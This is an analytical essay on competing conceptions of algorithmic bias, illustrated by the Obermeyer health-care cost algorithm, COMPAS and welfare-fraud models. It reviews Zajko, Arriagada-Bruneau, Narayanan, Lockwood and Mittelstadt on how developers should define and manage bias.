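Developers find this conception easy to work with. They name the quantity they want to predict, compare the predictions with recorded values, and look for a consistent gap, overall or within a group. Stinson (2022) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that morally important bias can result from statistical bias. The smile detector that failed more often on women is a simple example.

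However, a system can reproduce an injustice accurately. If an employer has always passed over women for promotion, a model that predicts its promotions perfectly has no statistical bias, and the employer can use it to keep passing them over.

### Departure from a norm

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), Danks and London define bias as "deviation from a standard". An estimate that differs from the true population value is statistically biased, and a judgement that departs from a moral norm is morally biased. Legal, social and psychological bias are defined in the same way. Waters and Honenberger propose a similar definition, "violations of a symmetry standard", which they take from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, author of *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). A symmetry standard requires two things to match, such as the treatment of two groups, or a dataset and the world it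 describes.

On this conception, a bias may be harmless or even desirable. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that prioritizes older adults over younger ones for flu vaccination. The model departs from equal treatment by age, but this is justified because older people are at greater risk.

The developer has to state the norm, measure the departure from it, and decide whether that departure is acceptable. Waters and Honenberger name three ways in which a bias can be a problem: it can misrepresent something, treat people unfairly, or violate an ideal of how to carry out a process. They give the example of American loan records from 1931 to 2023, a period that includes discrimination against women and non-white borrowers. The records are acceptable for describing past lending, but using them to predict who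 will repay a loan may be unfair.

One objection to the definition is that it doesn't specify which norm to use. ProPublica and Northpointe could both have accepted it without changing their minds about COMPAS, since ProPublica measured departures from equal error rates and Northpointe measured departures from equal predictive value. Waters and Honenberger's list helps a team notice different kinds of problem, but it includes "unfair treatment", and people disagree about what counts as unfair.

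### Reproduction of structural inequality

Under the structural conception, a system is biased when it continues or deepens a disadvantage that institutions have already imposed on a group, even if its outputs are accurate. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces such concerns to Joseph Weizenbaum, who developed an early computer system for Bank of America in the 1950s. He argued that computerised banking let large institutions entrench their hierarchies. Ruha Benjamin argued in 2019 that bias against racial minorities is often built into a technology rather than accidental.

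A developer who adopts this conception has to investigate how each variable got its values, and who gains or loses when a system acts on those values. Doing so would immediately expose the problem with the promotion model.

But the investigation has no clear stopping point. A low credit score may reflect low pay, which may reflect poor schooling, which may reflect decades of segregated housing. Each of these causes is relevant to whether a loan decision is just, but a developer at a bank can change almost none of them. Without some limit, she cannot say when she has dealt with the bias, and her manager cannot check whether she has.

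### Where a bias comes from

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the context of use. In the welfare department, investigators' old prejudices would produce preexisting bias in the labels. A database that cuts off long surnames, so that some families' records never match, would produce technical bias. Emergent bias would appear if the city kept using the model after the eligibility rules changed.

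These categories are distinct from the three conceptions, which concern what makes something a bias at all. Ghosh and Wilson report that Friedman and Nissenbaum reserved the word "bias" for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly. This definition is norm-relative and has a moral norm built in.

The categories are still useful under any of the three conceptions, because the origin of a bias affects the remedy. A developer can repair the surname field herself, but only the department can stop using an outdated model. *Biases in AI* (Hofmann, 2025) uses a similar division for health care, into input, system and application bias.

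### The health-care algorithm

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and more attention from nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such commercial algorithm. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

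The researchers examined primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured. They had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as data on the patients' later costs and health. Outside researchers can rarely get all of this for a commercial product.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

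Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration, which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. If *R* is the score and *Y* the outcome, the condition is E[*Y* | *R*, black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white], where E stands for the average. They tested it twice, first with cost as the outcome and then with health.

The algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, it cost $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

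The algorithm did badly on health. At the 97th percentile of its score, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients just above the threshold for sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps raised the black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

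Both results follow from a gap in spending. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

A developer could easily have missed this, because several simple comparisons look reassuring. Black patients' average cost was higher than white patients', at $8,442 against $7,540, since they were sicker overall. Their average score was slightly higher too. They made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of the group above the 97th percentile, which means that the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. The choice of norm therefore affects even the direction of the bias:

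| Norm | Finding | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| The model should not use race as an input | Race was not an input | None |
| Patients with equal scores should have equal costs | $5,147 for black and $4,995 for white patients at the median score | Very small |
| The groups should have equal selection rates | Black rate about 1.6 times the white rate | In favour of black patients |
| Patients with equal scores should be equally sick | 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | Against black patients |

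The programme exists to help people with complex health needs, so the last norm is the most relevant. Equal selection rates would have made matters worse because black patients were already sicker.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories also overlap here. The bias is preexisting because the spending gap existed before the algorithm. It is arguably also emergent, because the same scores would be fairly harmless if an insurer used them only to plan its budget.

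### What a developer would change

On the statistical conception, a developer asked to predict cost had almost nothing to repair. The score had a large statistical bias as an estimate of health, which was the real target, but she could not have found that bias by checking the model against its own cost labels. Someone had to decide that the programme should serve sick patients rather than expensive ones, which is not a statistical decision.

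If the norm is equal priority for equally sick patients, the remedy is to change the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but with different labels, using two thirds of their data, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
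|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the black share of the highest-risk group, and the models' overall performance was fairly similar. The 26.7 percent is well below the 46.5 percent in the simulation, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the simulation used illnesses that doctors later recorded, whereas a model has to predict them.

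A team that agreed to help the sickest patients would still have to choose between the last two labels. Care management works mainly by preventing acute crises, which is a reason to choose avoidable cost, but a count of chronic conditions is closer to what people ordinarily mean by being ill.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. This is good evidence that the norm-relative conception can produce usable instructions once somebody has chosen the norm. A developer can compare how sick patients are at each score, replace the label if the groups differ,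 and measure again.

The structural conception focuses on the spending gap itself. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of black patients. They cite a trial in which black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. A new label does not remove any of these causes, which may also distort it. A chronic condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so patients who rarely see a doctor could still look healthier than they are.

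A developer can check the new label against laboratory results and report the spending gap to the hospital's management, though she can't reform access to medicine. She also needs a way to decide whether the model is worth repairing. The course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 article from *Nature* in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus suggest two warning signs. One is that a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in the causal model. The other is that earlier attempts to fix the bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. They argue that in these cases an algorithmic fix "would paper over a system that needs fundamental change".

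Race plausibly influences nearly everything in an insurance claim, so their first warning sign was probably present in the health-care case. Yet the new label substantially reduced the bias. The hospital's doctors had done much less to correct it. Enrolled patients were 19.2 percent black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance according to the reported significance test. The warning signs are therefore more useful as a reason to look beyond the model than as a rule for abandoning it.

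Hofmann argues that nobody can eliminate every bias from an AI system, and that developers should reduce what they can and be open about the consequences of the rest. This gives developers another basis for finishing a project, but it doesn't define how much remaining bias is acceptable, and a careless team could use it as an excuse.

### How researchers use the word

Developers who consult the research cannot always tell which conception of bias a paper uses. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on AI bias related to human identity, published over ten years at four major computing venues. They report that 155 (82 percent) did not define bias.

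This figure depends on what counts as a definition. Of the 155 papers, 61 gave only examples, such as a translation system that assumes a doctor is male. The other 94 treated bias purely mathematically, usually by specifying a metric. Ghosh and Wilson don't accept a formula alone as a definition, and they urge researchers to go beyond mathematical conceptions of bias. If formulas do count, the share of papers with no definition falls to 61 of 189, or 32 percent. The remaining 34 papers defined bias in words. One of these, by Guan and colleagues, explicitly defines bias relative to norms, as favouring some people in ways that "deviate from accepted standards".

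Ghosh and Wilson also found that 163 papers (86 percent) introduced a new benchmark or method for reducing bias, but only 20 (10.6 percent) recommended how to apply their findings in real systems. They call this an "academia-industry gap". The shortage of published instructions is a problem for developers, but it does not show how much of the research companies use. Ghosh and Wilson did not survey companies, and they acknowledge that researchers may have advised developers privately or cut such advice to meet page limits.

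*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger review, covering 6,520 articles published since 2000. The researchers used a topic model to find groups of words that tend to occur together in the abstracts, then interpreted those groups. They identified 18 topics in four themes: algorithmic bias (five topics), application-specific bias (six), data bias (four), and social and ethical bias (three). Across these they found two broad conceptions of bias, a technical one (inaccuracy) and a sociotechnical one (unfair social consequences).

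Some of the variety they found comes from unrelated uses of the word "bias", rather than from disagreement about justice. In a neural network, a "bias" is an adjustable number that helps determine the output of an artificial neuron. In magnetic resonance imaging, a "bias field" is a smooth distortion of the picture. Computer vision researchers deliberately build in "center bias", people's tendency to look at the middle of a scene.

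The boundary between the two conceptions is also loose. Jarrahi and colleagues class the data bias theme as mainly sociotechnical, although it includes work on how quickly image-recognition networks learn. They acknowledge that many topics mix the two conceptions, and they do not report what share of the articles uses each.

Both reviews support the conclusion that a developer who searches the academic literature will find several meanings of bias, often without an explanation of which one the researchers intend. This could plausibly lead to misunderstanding between academia and industry, but the reviews did not measure it. Both examined academic publications, so neither can establish how developers in companies understand bias.

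### The norm-relative conception as common ground

Danks and London argue that debates about algorithmic bias become confused because people use the word sometimes as a neutral description and sometimes as a criticism. Under the norm-relative conception, anyone who alleges bias must name the norm and the people affected, which reduces this confusion. One member of a hospital's team might say that the scores depart from equal priority for equally sick patients, to the disadvantage of black patients. Another might say that the scores predict cost equally well for both groups. Both are right, so they can discuss which norm the programme should follow instead of arguing about the data.

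The other two conceptions largely fit within this one. Statistical error is a departure from the true value, and the reproduction of inequality is a departure from the norm that a system should not add to existing disadvantage. The team can also decide that some departures are justified, as with flu vaccination, and that some are not the developer's responsibility to correct. Danks and London note that developers can sometimes compensate for a problematic bias by adjusting the algorithm, but in other cases the people who use the results have to adjust. A hospital might keep the cost predictions for its budget and use a different score to choose patients for extra care.

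The norm-relative conception leaves out the cause of a departure from the norm. The smile detector and the hiring model trained on human ratings both served women worse than men, but more data helped only the detector. Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories, or a structural analysis, would help a developer tell such cases apart.

The norm-relative conception also doesn't specify which norm to use, and a team in a hurry is likely to adopt whichever one its industry already uses. In health care, that norm was accuracy in predicting cost. The Society of Actuaries used it in its 2016 evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. A developer who applied that norm to both racial groups would have found almost no bias, and the norm-relative conception would have given her no reason to look for a better norm.

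## Whether developers should replace the concept of bias with theories of inequality

A developer who suspects that her industry has chosen the wrong norm needs a way to find a better one. The sociologist Mike Zajko doubts that the concept of bias will help her. In *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020; revised journal version 2021), he argues that developers should often drop the word and instead name particular inequalities, such as those of class, gender or colonial rule. If he is right, a team told to remove racial bias from a model has a poor description of its task.

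### Zajko's argument

Zajko calls an approach conservative if it preserves existing power relations, whatever the politics of the people who take it, and radical if it tries to change them. He thinks most work on AI is conservative in this sense, and that the vocabulary of bias helps to keep it that way. His argument has four premises:

1. When researchers call a system biased, they mean that it is either inaccurate or undesirable. "Societal bias" has the second meaning, because a system can reproduce an unjust society accurately.
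2. Someone who calls a result undesirable has not yet said what result would be desirable.
3. Social theorists have more specific terms for what is wrong, such as patriarchy or settler colonialism (a social order in which settlers take land from its indigenous inhabitants), and can explain how these arrangements persist.
4. The terms people use affect how they formulate a problem, and therefore which remedies they look for.

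He concludes that developers should often drop "bias" when a more specific account of the inequality exists. His examples show that changing the term can matter a lot.

| Case | Question about bias | Question about inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Predatory lending | Do lenders target some groups more than others? | What keeps poor people poor? |
| Software that classifies faces by gender | Is it equally accurate for men and women? | Should software sort everyone into two genders? |
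| Decisions about indigenous people in Canada | Do the decision-makers discriminate? | Would the system support indigenous sovereignty? |

The lending example is the most persuasive, because a lender could pass the test in the middle column by exploiting everyone equally. In the Canadian case, treating Indigenous people exactly like other citizens would remove discrimination, but Zajko considers this a form of assimilation, while Canada's official goal is reconciliation.

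To look for bias, the welfare team would compare how often the model wrongly flags people in different groups. If it instead asked why the city watches poor residents so closely, it might propose a different project, such as a model that finds people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied.

The second premise is true of people who talk about bias without defining it, as many do, but not of the norm-relative conception. Someone who calls a system biased because it departs from equal priority for equally sick patients has already said what would be desirable. The word "inequality" doesn't supply a goal by itself either, as Zajko's discussion of two ideals shows. Under equality of opportunity, an employer treats equally qualified candidates alike. Under substantive equality, somebody also has to address why some groups are more often qualified, for example by improving the schools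 that disadvantaged children attend. A hiring model could satisfy the first ideal and do nothing for the second, so its developers would still have to choose between them.

Zajko supports the fourth premise with an episode from 2020. A system for adding detail to low-resolution pictures turned non-white faces, including Barack Obama's, into white ones. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, commented on Twitter that such systems are biased when their data is biased. Hundreds of people joined the argument that followed, and several remarked that the participants meant different things by "bias". Zajko objects that once researchers have located the bias in the data, they can treat the inequality behind the data as somebody else's problem.

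The episode shows that people can read the word "bias" narrowly, but not that they have to. Obermeyer and colleagues called their finding about the health-care algorithm "racial bias" and still looked for its social causes. Nobody in this debate has compared the remedies developers propose when they talk about bias with those they propose when they talk about inequality.

### Situated knowledge and strong objectivity

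A project can use social theory without dropping the word "bias". *Situated Algorithms* (Draude, Klumbyte and colleagues, 2019) still aims to produce less biased systems, and draws on feminist philosophy of science to do so. *The Bias Network Approach* (Arriagada Bruneau, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Leeds, explains the two ideas that *Situated Algorithms* relies on.

Donna Haraway used the phrase "situated knowledges" to argue that people always know things from a particular position, which makes some things easy to see and hides others. This doesn't mean that all opinions are equally good. Haraway thought that people could reach a larger view by joining their partial ones, and that anyone who claims to see from nowhere has failed to notice the limits of their own position. Draude and colleagues warn that software developers may mistake their own perspective for the user's.

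Researchers usually try to be objective by setting their personal views aside. Sandra Harding considers this weak because it leaves in place any assumption that nearly everyone in a field shares, and such assumptions can affect which problem researchers choose, what data they collect and when they decide to stop. Her more demanding standard, strong objectivity, requires researchers to examine themselves as critically as their subject and to start from the perspective of people outside the field, especially those whom powerful institutions have disadvantaged. Harding adds that even a little distance from prevailing assumptions can be enough.

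Suppose the welfare department's records count an applicant who never answers a letter as having made an error. The developers see nothing unusual in this label, but someone who has lived in temporary housing may know that letters there often arrive late or not at all. The team could then check whether unanswered letters are more common at temporary addresses, and correct the label if they are. Strong objectivity is easiest to defend in this form, where a disadvantaged person's experience suggests a hypothesis and the team tests it with ordinary data, because disadvantaged people can also be mistaken and often disagree with one another.

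Draude and colleagues turn these ideas into four groups of questions, which they want teams to ask repeatedly:

- People: who is involved or affected, and who benefits?
- Place: where do the data come from, what do they contain, and how will the system affect their sources?
- Power: what hierarchies exist between the people who start the project, those who benefit and those it affects, and could these relations be more equal?
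- Participation: who takes part in the design, and which technical, social and cultural systems will matter when people use the result?

A developer can answer most of the questions about people and place from documents and interviews. She may answer the question about power easily but be unable to act on the answer. The questions also come without guidance on how to use the answers, so two teams could answer them identically and build very different systems. Draude and colleagues concede that their recommendations "may not be instantly actionable".

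### Objections to dropping the word

Arriagada Bruneau agrees with Zajko that developers need a wider view of bias, but rejects his conclusion, objecting that he asks too much of them. In the 2021 version of his paper, he expects any developer who deals with racial bias to understand at least the nature of race and how society produces racial inequality. Most developers would need a different education to do this. It's also unclear when they would have learned enough, since Zajko notes that critical race theorists, neo-Marxists and other scholars of race disagree about basic concepts.

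Zajko could reply that he wants collaboration and doesn't expect each developer to become a sociologist. In the 2021 version, he writes that interdisciplinary engagement "needs to happen early", before anyone has decided what problem the system will solve. This answers much of the objection, because a developer who works beside a sociologist needs to know only enough to ask good questions and follow the answers, which she might learn in weeks.

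The reply has a drawback, though, because Zajko sees the sociologist as more than a consultant who supplies missing context. He describes interdisciplinary work as "interference", in which one discipline can transform another's problem. A sociologist hired to improve a firm's hiring model might tell the firm to change how it hires, or to abandon the model. Developers would then need less expertise, but the firm would have to be much more willing to change its plans.

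Arriagada Bruneau also doubts that developers would use knowledge of theory in their decisions. This doubt is plausible, and it applies to any guidance that asks only for understanding. But it counts against theory only as a complete method, which Zajko can accept. Developers still need some knowledge, because a developer who doesn't know that patrol patterns affect arrest records has no reason to question arrests as a prediction target, however much authority she has.

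She briefly objects that expecting this depth of understanding may make it harder to establish what developers are responsible for. For example, a team could blame its results on colonialism while nobody takes responsibility for the threshold. Zajko sees the same danger in the vocabulary of bias, since developers can blame biased data and defend everything else they did. The remedy under either vocabulary is to record who chose the target and who approved the threshold.

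Her remaining objection is that developers would lose categories that work. She divides biases into technical, cognitive and societal ones, and wants developers to identify a bias by category before they analyse the inequalities involved. In her example of a feedback loop, voice assistants work better for native speakers of English, so other people use them less. The companies then collect fewer recordings of other accents, and the assistants have less chance to improve. A theory of linguistic inequality might explain why the first version neglected these speakers, but developers also need to know about the loop, because it means they can't correct the problem with recordings from current users. Many of the people they need to record have stopped using the product.

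Zajko doesn't want to abolish every use of "bias", so this objection isn't decisive. He accepts that developers can address inaccuracy with better data, measurement and design, and his conclusion covers only cases where a more specific account of inequality is available. But many cases involve both inaccuracy and inequality. In the health-care example, researchers found the racial gap by measuring the score's error in estimating health, and they needed an account of unequal access to medicine to explain it. A team with only the theory might have suspected the gap without being able to show a hospital its size.

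Arriagada Bruneau therefore calls for an "intermediate solution" that keeps part of Zajko's conceptual depth in a form developers can use. She proposes a method of guided discussion called the Bias Network Approach. Her objections support this solution better than they support rejecting Zajko's view. Developers can use "bias" to state and measure a departure from a norm while also using a theory of inequality to explain the departure and question the norm.

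### From mitigating bias to managing it

By July 2026, Arriagada-Bruneau had moved closer to his view. She now argues in *Bias in the Machine* that most work on AI bias suffers from an "isolationist problem" in that it treats bias as a separate flaw inside the technology. She distinguishes three forms.

Ontological isolation is the mistake of treating bias as a property of a dataset or model rather than of its relations with users and institutions. Epistemic isolation is the assumption that only technical knowledge is relevant, which excludes legal scholars, social scientists and the people affected from a project. Practical isolation is the habit of making separate technical corrections without changing institutions. For example, a company might add faces from underrepresented groups to a training set without asking why they had been left out.

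A reviewer suggested that all this was simply part of technocentrism, the belief that technology can solve social problems. Arriagada-Bruneau answers that isolation comes before technocentrism, because once people have described bias as a defect in a product, an engineering solution seems natural and sufficient. Her argument closely resembles Zajko's premise that how people describe a problem determines which remedies they seek, though he blames the word "bias" and she blames a way of thinking about it.

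Some of her evidence doesn't establish her claim that bias is a relation between technology and institutions. She cites a study by Degelin and colleagues of language models that recommend research grants. The models remained biased against black lead researchers after the team balanced the data and removed explicit markers of identity, and balancing sometimes made matters worse for Asian and Hispanic researchers. This is good evidence that bias may not be confined to one removable part of a dataset, but a bias spread throughout a model is still inside the technology. COMPAS is a better case for her claim, because policing helped produce the arrests that the model predicts.

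She proposes that organisations manage bias as a permanent condition instead of trying to mitigate it once and for all. She illustrates this in three parts, using COMPAS.

Contextualisation means treating data as the product of institutions before treating it as material for statistics. Developers would ask how police and courts produced the records, and would document this alongside the usual technical details. Criminologists, lawyers and community organisations would take part while the team was still defining the problem. They might point out that greater accuracy can be harmful, because a better predictor of arrest is also a better predictor of where police focus.

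Institutionalisation gives these tasks a permanent place in the organisation. A review body with people from several departments would have the power to make decisions as well as give advice. It would record the fairness criterion, the trade-offs and any dissent. Judges and defendants would be able to report patterns of harm to someone who could act on them. She thinks some of this would require regulation, since COMPAS belonged to a private company that kept its algorithm secret.

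Iteration means continuing to assess the system after launch. People who are detained can lose their jobs and homes, which makes them look riskier the next time, so the system may change the population it was designed to assess. An organisation would track detention rates and sentences as well as accuracy, and would withdraw the system if it kept deepening inequality despite adjustments.

This meets her own objection that Zajko asked too much of developers, at least as far as knowledge is concerned. She says explicitly that developers don't have to solve structural injustice, and she leaves much of the interpretation to other experts. Part of the developer's job becomes explaining the model to colleagues and turning their concerns into design requirements. Developers would still have to understand those concerns fairly well, so some of Zajko's demand remains.

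Arriagada-Bruneau admits that these practices are demanding and that commercial and government projects often lack the conditions for them, which she considers mainly a failure of governance. A welfare team with a month can't create a review body or follow applicants for years. It could spend two days with a caseworker, name an official who has the power to stop the system, and set a date for the first review, but this would be a much smaller programme than hers. If collaboration makes her proposal reasonable for developers, it makes Zajko's reasonable too, and she can no longer object that his is too demanding.

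Management also needs more definite targets than she provides. She criticises mitigation for encouraging teams to launch once bias falls below a threshold. But an organisation can't decide to withdraw a system for deepening inequality unless it has said how it will measure inequality and how much is too much. It should do this before launch, when it has less to lose by setting a strict limit.

### Whether fairness can belong to an algorithm

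Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that people who debate whether an algorithm is fair make a category error, meaning that they ascribe a property to something that can't have it. In his view, an algorithm's statistical properties have little bearing on justice, and studying the algorithm can't establish whether the whole decision-making system is fair.

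He illustrates the gap with a study of bail in Kentucky. After the state introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, although within any one county the increase in releases was similar for both. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties had become more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, which a developer could not find by testing the scores alone. For example, a rural county with 90 white and 10 black defendants might raise its release rate by 20 percentage points, while a city with 50 of each raises its rate by 5 points. The combined release rate would then rise by nearly 15 points for white defendants and by 7.5 points for black defendants.

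Narayanan also objects that comparisons between groups miss harms that everyone suffers. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, it might still be unjust to detain people for crimes they haven't committed. Companies that sell software for rating job candidates from video interviews advertise that it has passed bias audits. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether such software predicts job performance. Journalists testing one product found that its scores rose when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. He calls a fairness correction to such software a bandage for a bandage, because the software itself distracts employers from a hiring process that doesn't work.

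"Category error" is too strong for some of this. Narayanan accepts that fairness metrics can serve as diagnostics that alert people to discrimination in the larger system. An unequal error rate can therefore be evidence of unfairness without being the unfairness itself. He also lists a few successes, such as Amazon scrapping a CV-screening program after finding that it was biased against women. His argument is effective against treating a metric as the goal, but much less effective against using one as a diagnostic.

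Narayanan agrees with Zajko that the usual questions are too narrow, but disagrees about who can choose the goal. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in some areas, and an investigation found that black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but asks how far one company must make up for centuries of discrimination, and who should decide. He answers that the decision belongs to democratic politics, broadly understood, and that developers have no authority to make it. He also notes that redistribution remains unpopular in the United States. Zajko's advice to name a desirable outcome leaves this problem unsolved, because a developer who adopts decolonisation as her goal may have no more right to impose it than another developer has to impose efficiency.

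Naming the goal first is also difficult in practice. Narayanan draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in his 1959 paper on "muddling through" that officials can't rank their values in the abstract but discover what they prefer by comparing particular policies. If the welfare team asks managers whether they care more about fraud or needless investigations, the managers will probably say both. If the team instead shows them three thresholds, with the expected number of missed errors and wrongly investigated people for each, they have to make a choice that others can see and criticise.

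Research can inform such choices. Stevenson and Mayson, whom Narayanan cites, asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so bad that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention, and no existing tool could identify defendants that dangerous. Other methods might give a different threshold, but the study addresses where to set it, which theories of inequality and fairness metrics both tend to leave open. Narayanan wants more work of this kind, with more technical detail than structural critics usually offer and more attention to institutions than research on metrics has given.

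### Equity Bias

*Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) keeps the word "bias" but argues that bias shows whose knowledge a system contains, and that developers should add more perspectives instead of trying to remove it. The argument draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that people can understand something new only by starting from prior assumptions, which he called prejudices. It also draws on Miranda Fricker's account of epistemic injustice, the wrong done to someone as a knower. This happens when listeners distrust a speaker out of prejudice, or when a society lacks the concepts people need to describe their experience, as when women had no term for sexual harassment.

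Lockwood presents her framework as practical and divides it into three stages. In "Equity Archaeology", a team finds out whose assumptions shaped the data and goals. In "Co-Creating Meaning", the people affected help define the problem and what counts as success. "Ongoing Accountability" continues after launch, with regular input from the community. The stages closely resemble contextualisation and iteration but give outsiders a larger role in the design.

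Her main example is forecasting dengue fever in Southeast Asia. Models commonly rely on official data, though social media can give earlier signs of an outbreak. She proposes that health workers and community organisations help separate these signs from misinformation, but she describes no trial of the framework. According to its title, the study she cites for the value of social media used it as a proxy for people's movements, which is very different from letting people help interpret an outbreak.

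The concept is also too broad to guide a developer. Lockwood counts society's condemnation of human trafficking as a bias worth keeping. If "bias" covers both justified moral judgements and racial prejudice, a developer needs another standard to decide which biases to add and which to resist. Lockwood recognises that not every perspective is relevant to every system and that some conflicts may be impossible to reconcile, but she offers no procedure for deciding.

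She also says that teams still need tools for carrying out Equity Archaeology and for designing systems with people who see the world differently, which are the parts a developer would use. The paper's most definite suggestion comes from an example about severe weather, in which a standing board of community members can trigger a redesign. A city could set up such a board for its welfare model, but it would also have to decide who sits on the board and what the developers must do when the board objects.

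## Why agreed principles leave engineering choices open

Zajko and Lockwood ask developers to learn unfamiliar theories. The principles in AI guidelines are much easier to accept, because the words are familiar and hardly anyone opposes fairness, privacy or avoiding harm. But a developer can accept all of these principles and still have no reason to choose one threshold over another.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

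AI guidelines have converged on principles much like those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that these principles will probably achieve less in AI than in medicine, because AI developers lack four things that help principles work in medicine: a common aim backed by duties to the patient, a professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2019.

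Doctors disagree about what health is but share the aim of promoting it in their patients. They also have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first. Private companies and their employees owe such duties mainly to shareholders. Some AI companies have since made promises that sound similar. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the document describing how the company wants its models to behave, mentions a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This promise is voluntary and concerns users. A doctor's patient is both the client and the person treated, but an investigator uses a welfare model to score somebody else. Mittelstadt allows that public bodies may be implicitly committed to the public interest. Amsterdam presumably had that commitment when it built Smart Check, but some bias remained, so a shared aim is not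 enough to remove it.

Medicine developed its detailed standards partly in response to its worst failures. Nazi experiments on humans led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about the Belmont Report of 1978. Mittelstadt found no comparable turning points in AI. He also considered the codes of the main computing associations too short and theoretical to describe a good developer. AI now has well-known failures too, including the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, but a developer who repeated that mistake would be unlikely to lose the right to practise.

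Methods have multiplied faster than the evidence that they work, as Carroll and colleagues found when they looked for designs that an ethics framework had changed. Mittelstadt's main argument about methods, which would hold even if there were more evidence, is that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements people derive from it. If everyone endorses fairness and a team turns it into "equal false positive rates", the team needs a separate argument for that step, because the others agreed only to fairness.

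Accountability has changed the most. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on organisations that provide or use high-risk systems, which put much more pressure on them than a voluntary code does. But the Act does not turn development into a profession. Most developers never needed a licence, so they cannot be stopped from working by losing one, as a doctor can. Mittelstadt proposed licensing at least the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, but noted that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress.

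If AI development acquired all four things, developers would probably be more careful, and it would be easier to hold them responsible. But someone would still have to choose between competing readings of fairness. A duty to the patient guides a doctor treating one person, but it helps much less when two patients need the same intensive-care bed and the hospital needs a rule of priority. The same problem arises constantly when a model ranks thousands of applicants. Medical principles leave choices open too, and medical institutions settle many of them. Mittelstadt observes that principles rarely feature explicitly in clinical decisions, which mostly follow institutional policies that take the principles into account.

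### The four principles and their critics

The medical principles come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. They are respect for autonomy (letting people make their own decisions), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Philosophers call them mid-level principles because they lie between general moral theories and judgements about particular cases. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a Kantian, who stresses respect for persons, may disagree about why it is wrong to deceive a patient. Both can accept respect for autonomy as a principle, so a committee can adopt it without agreeing on a moral theory. Writers on AI usually call the same principles "high-level" because they are much more general than the requirements for a piece of software.

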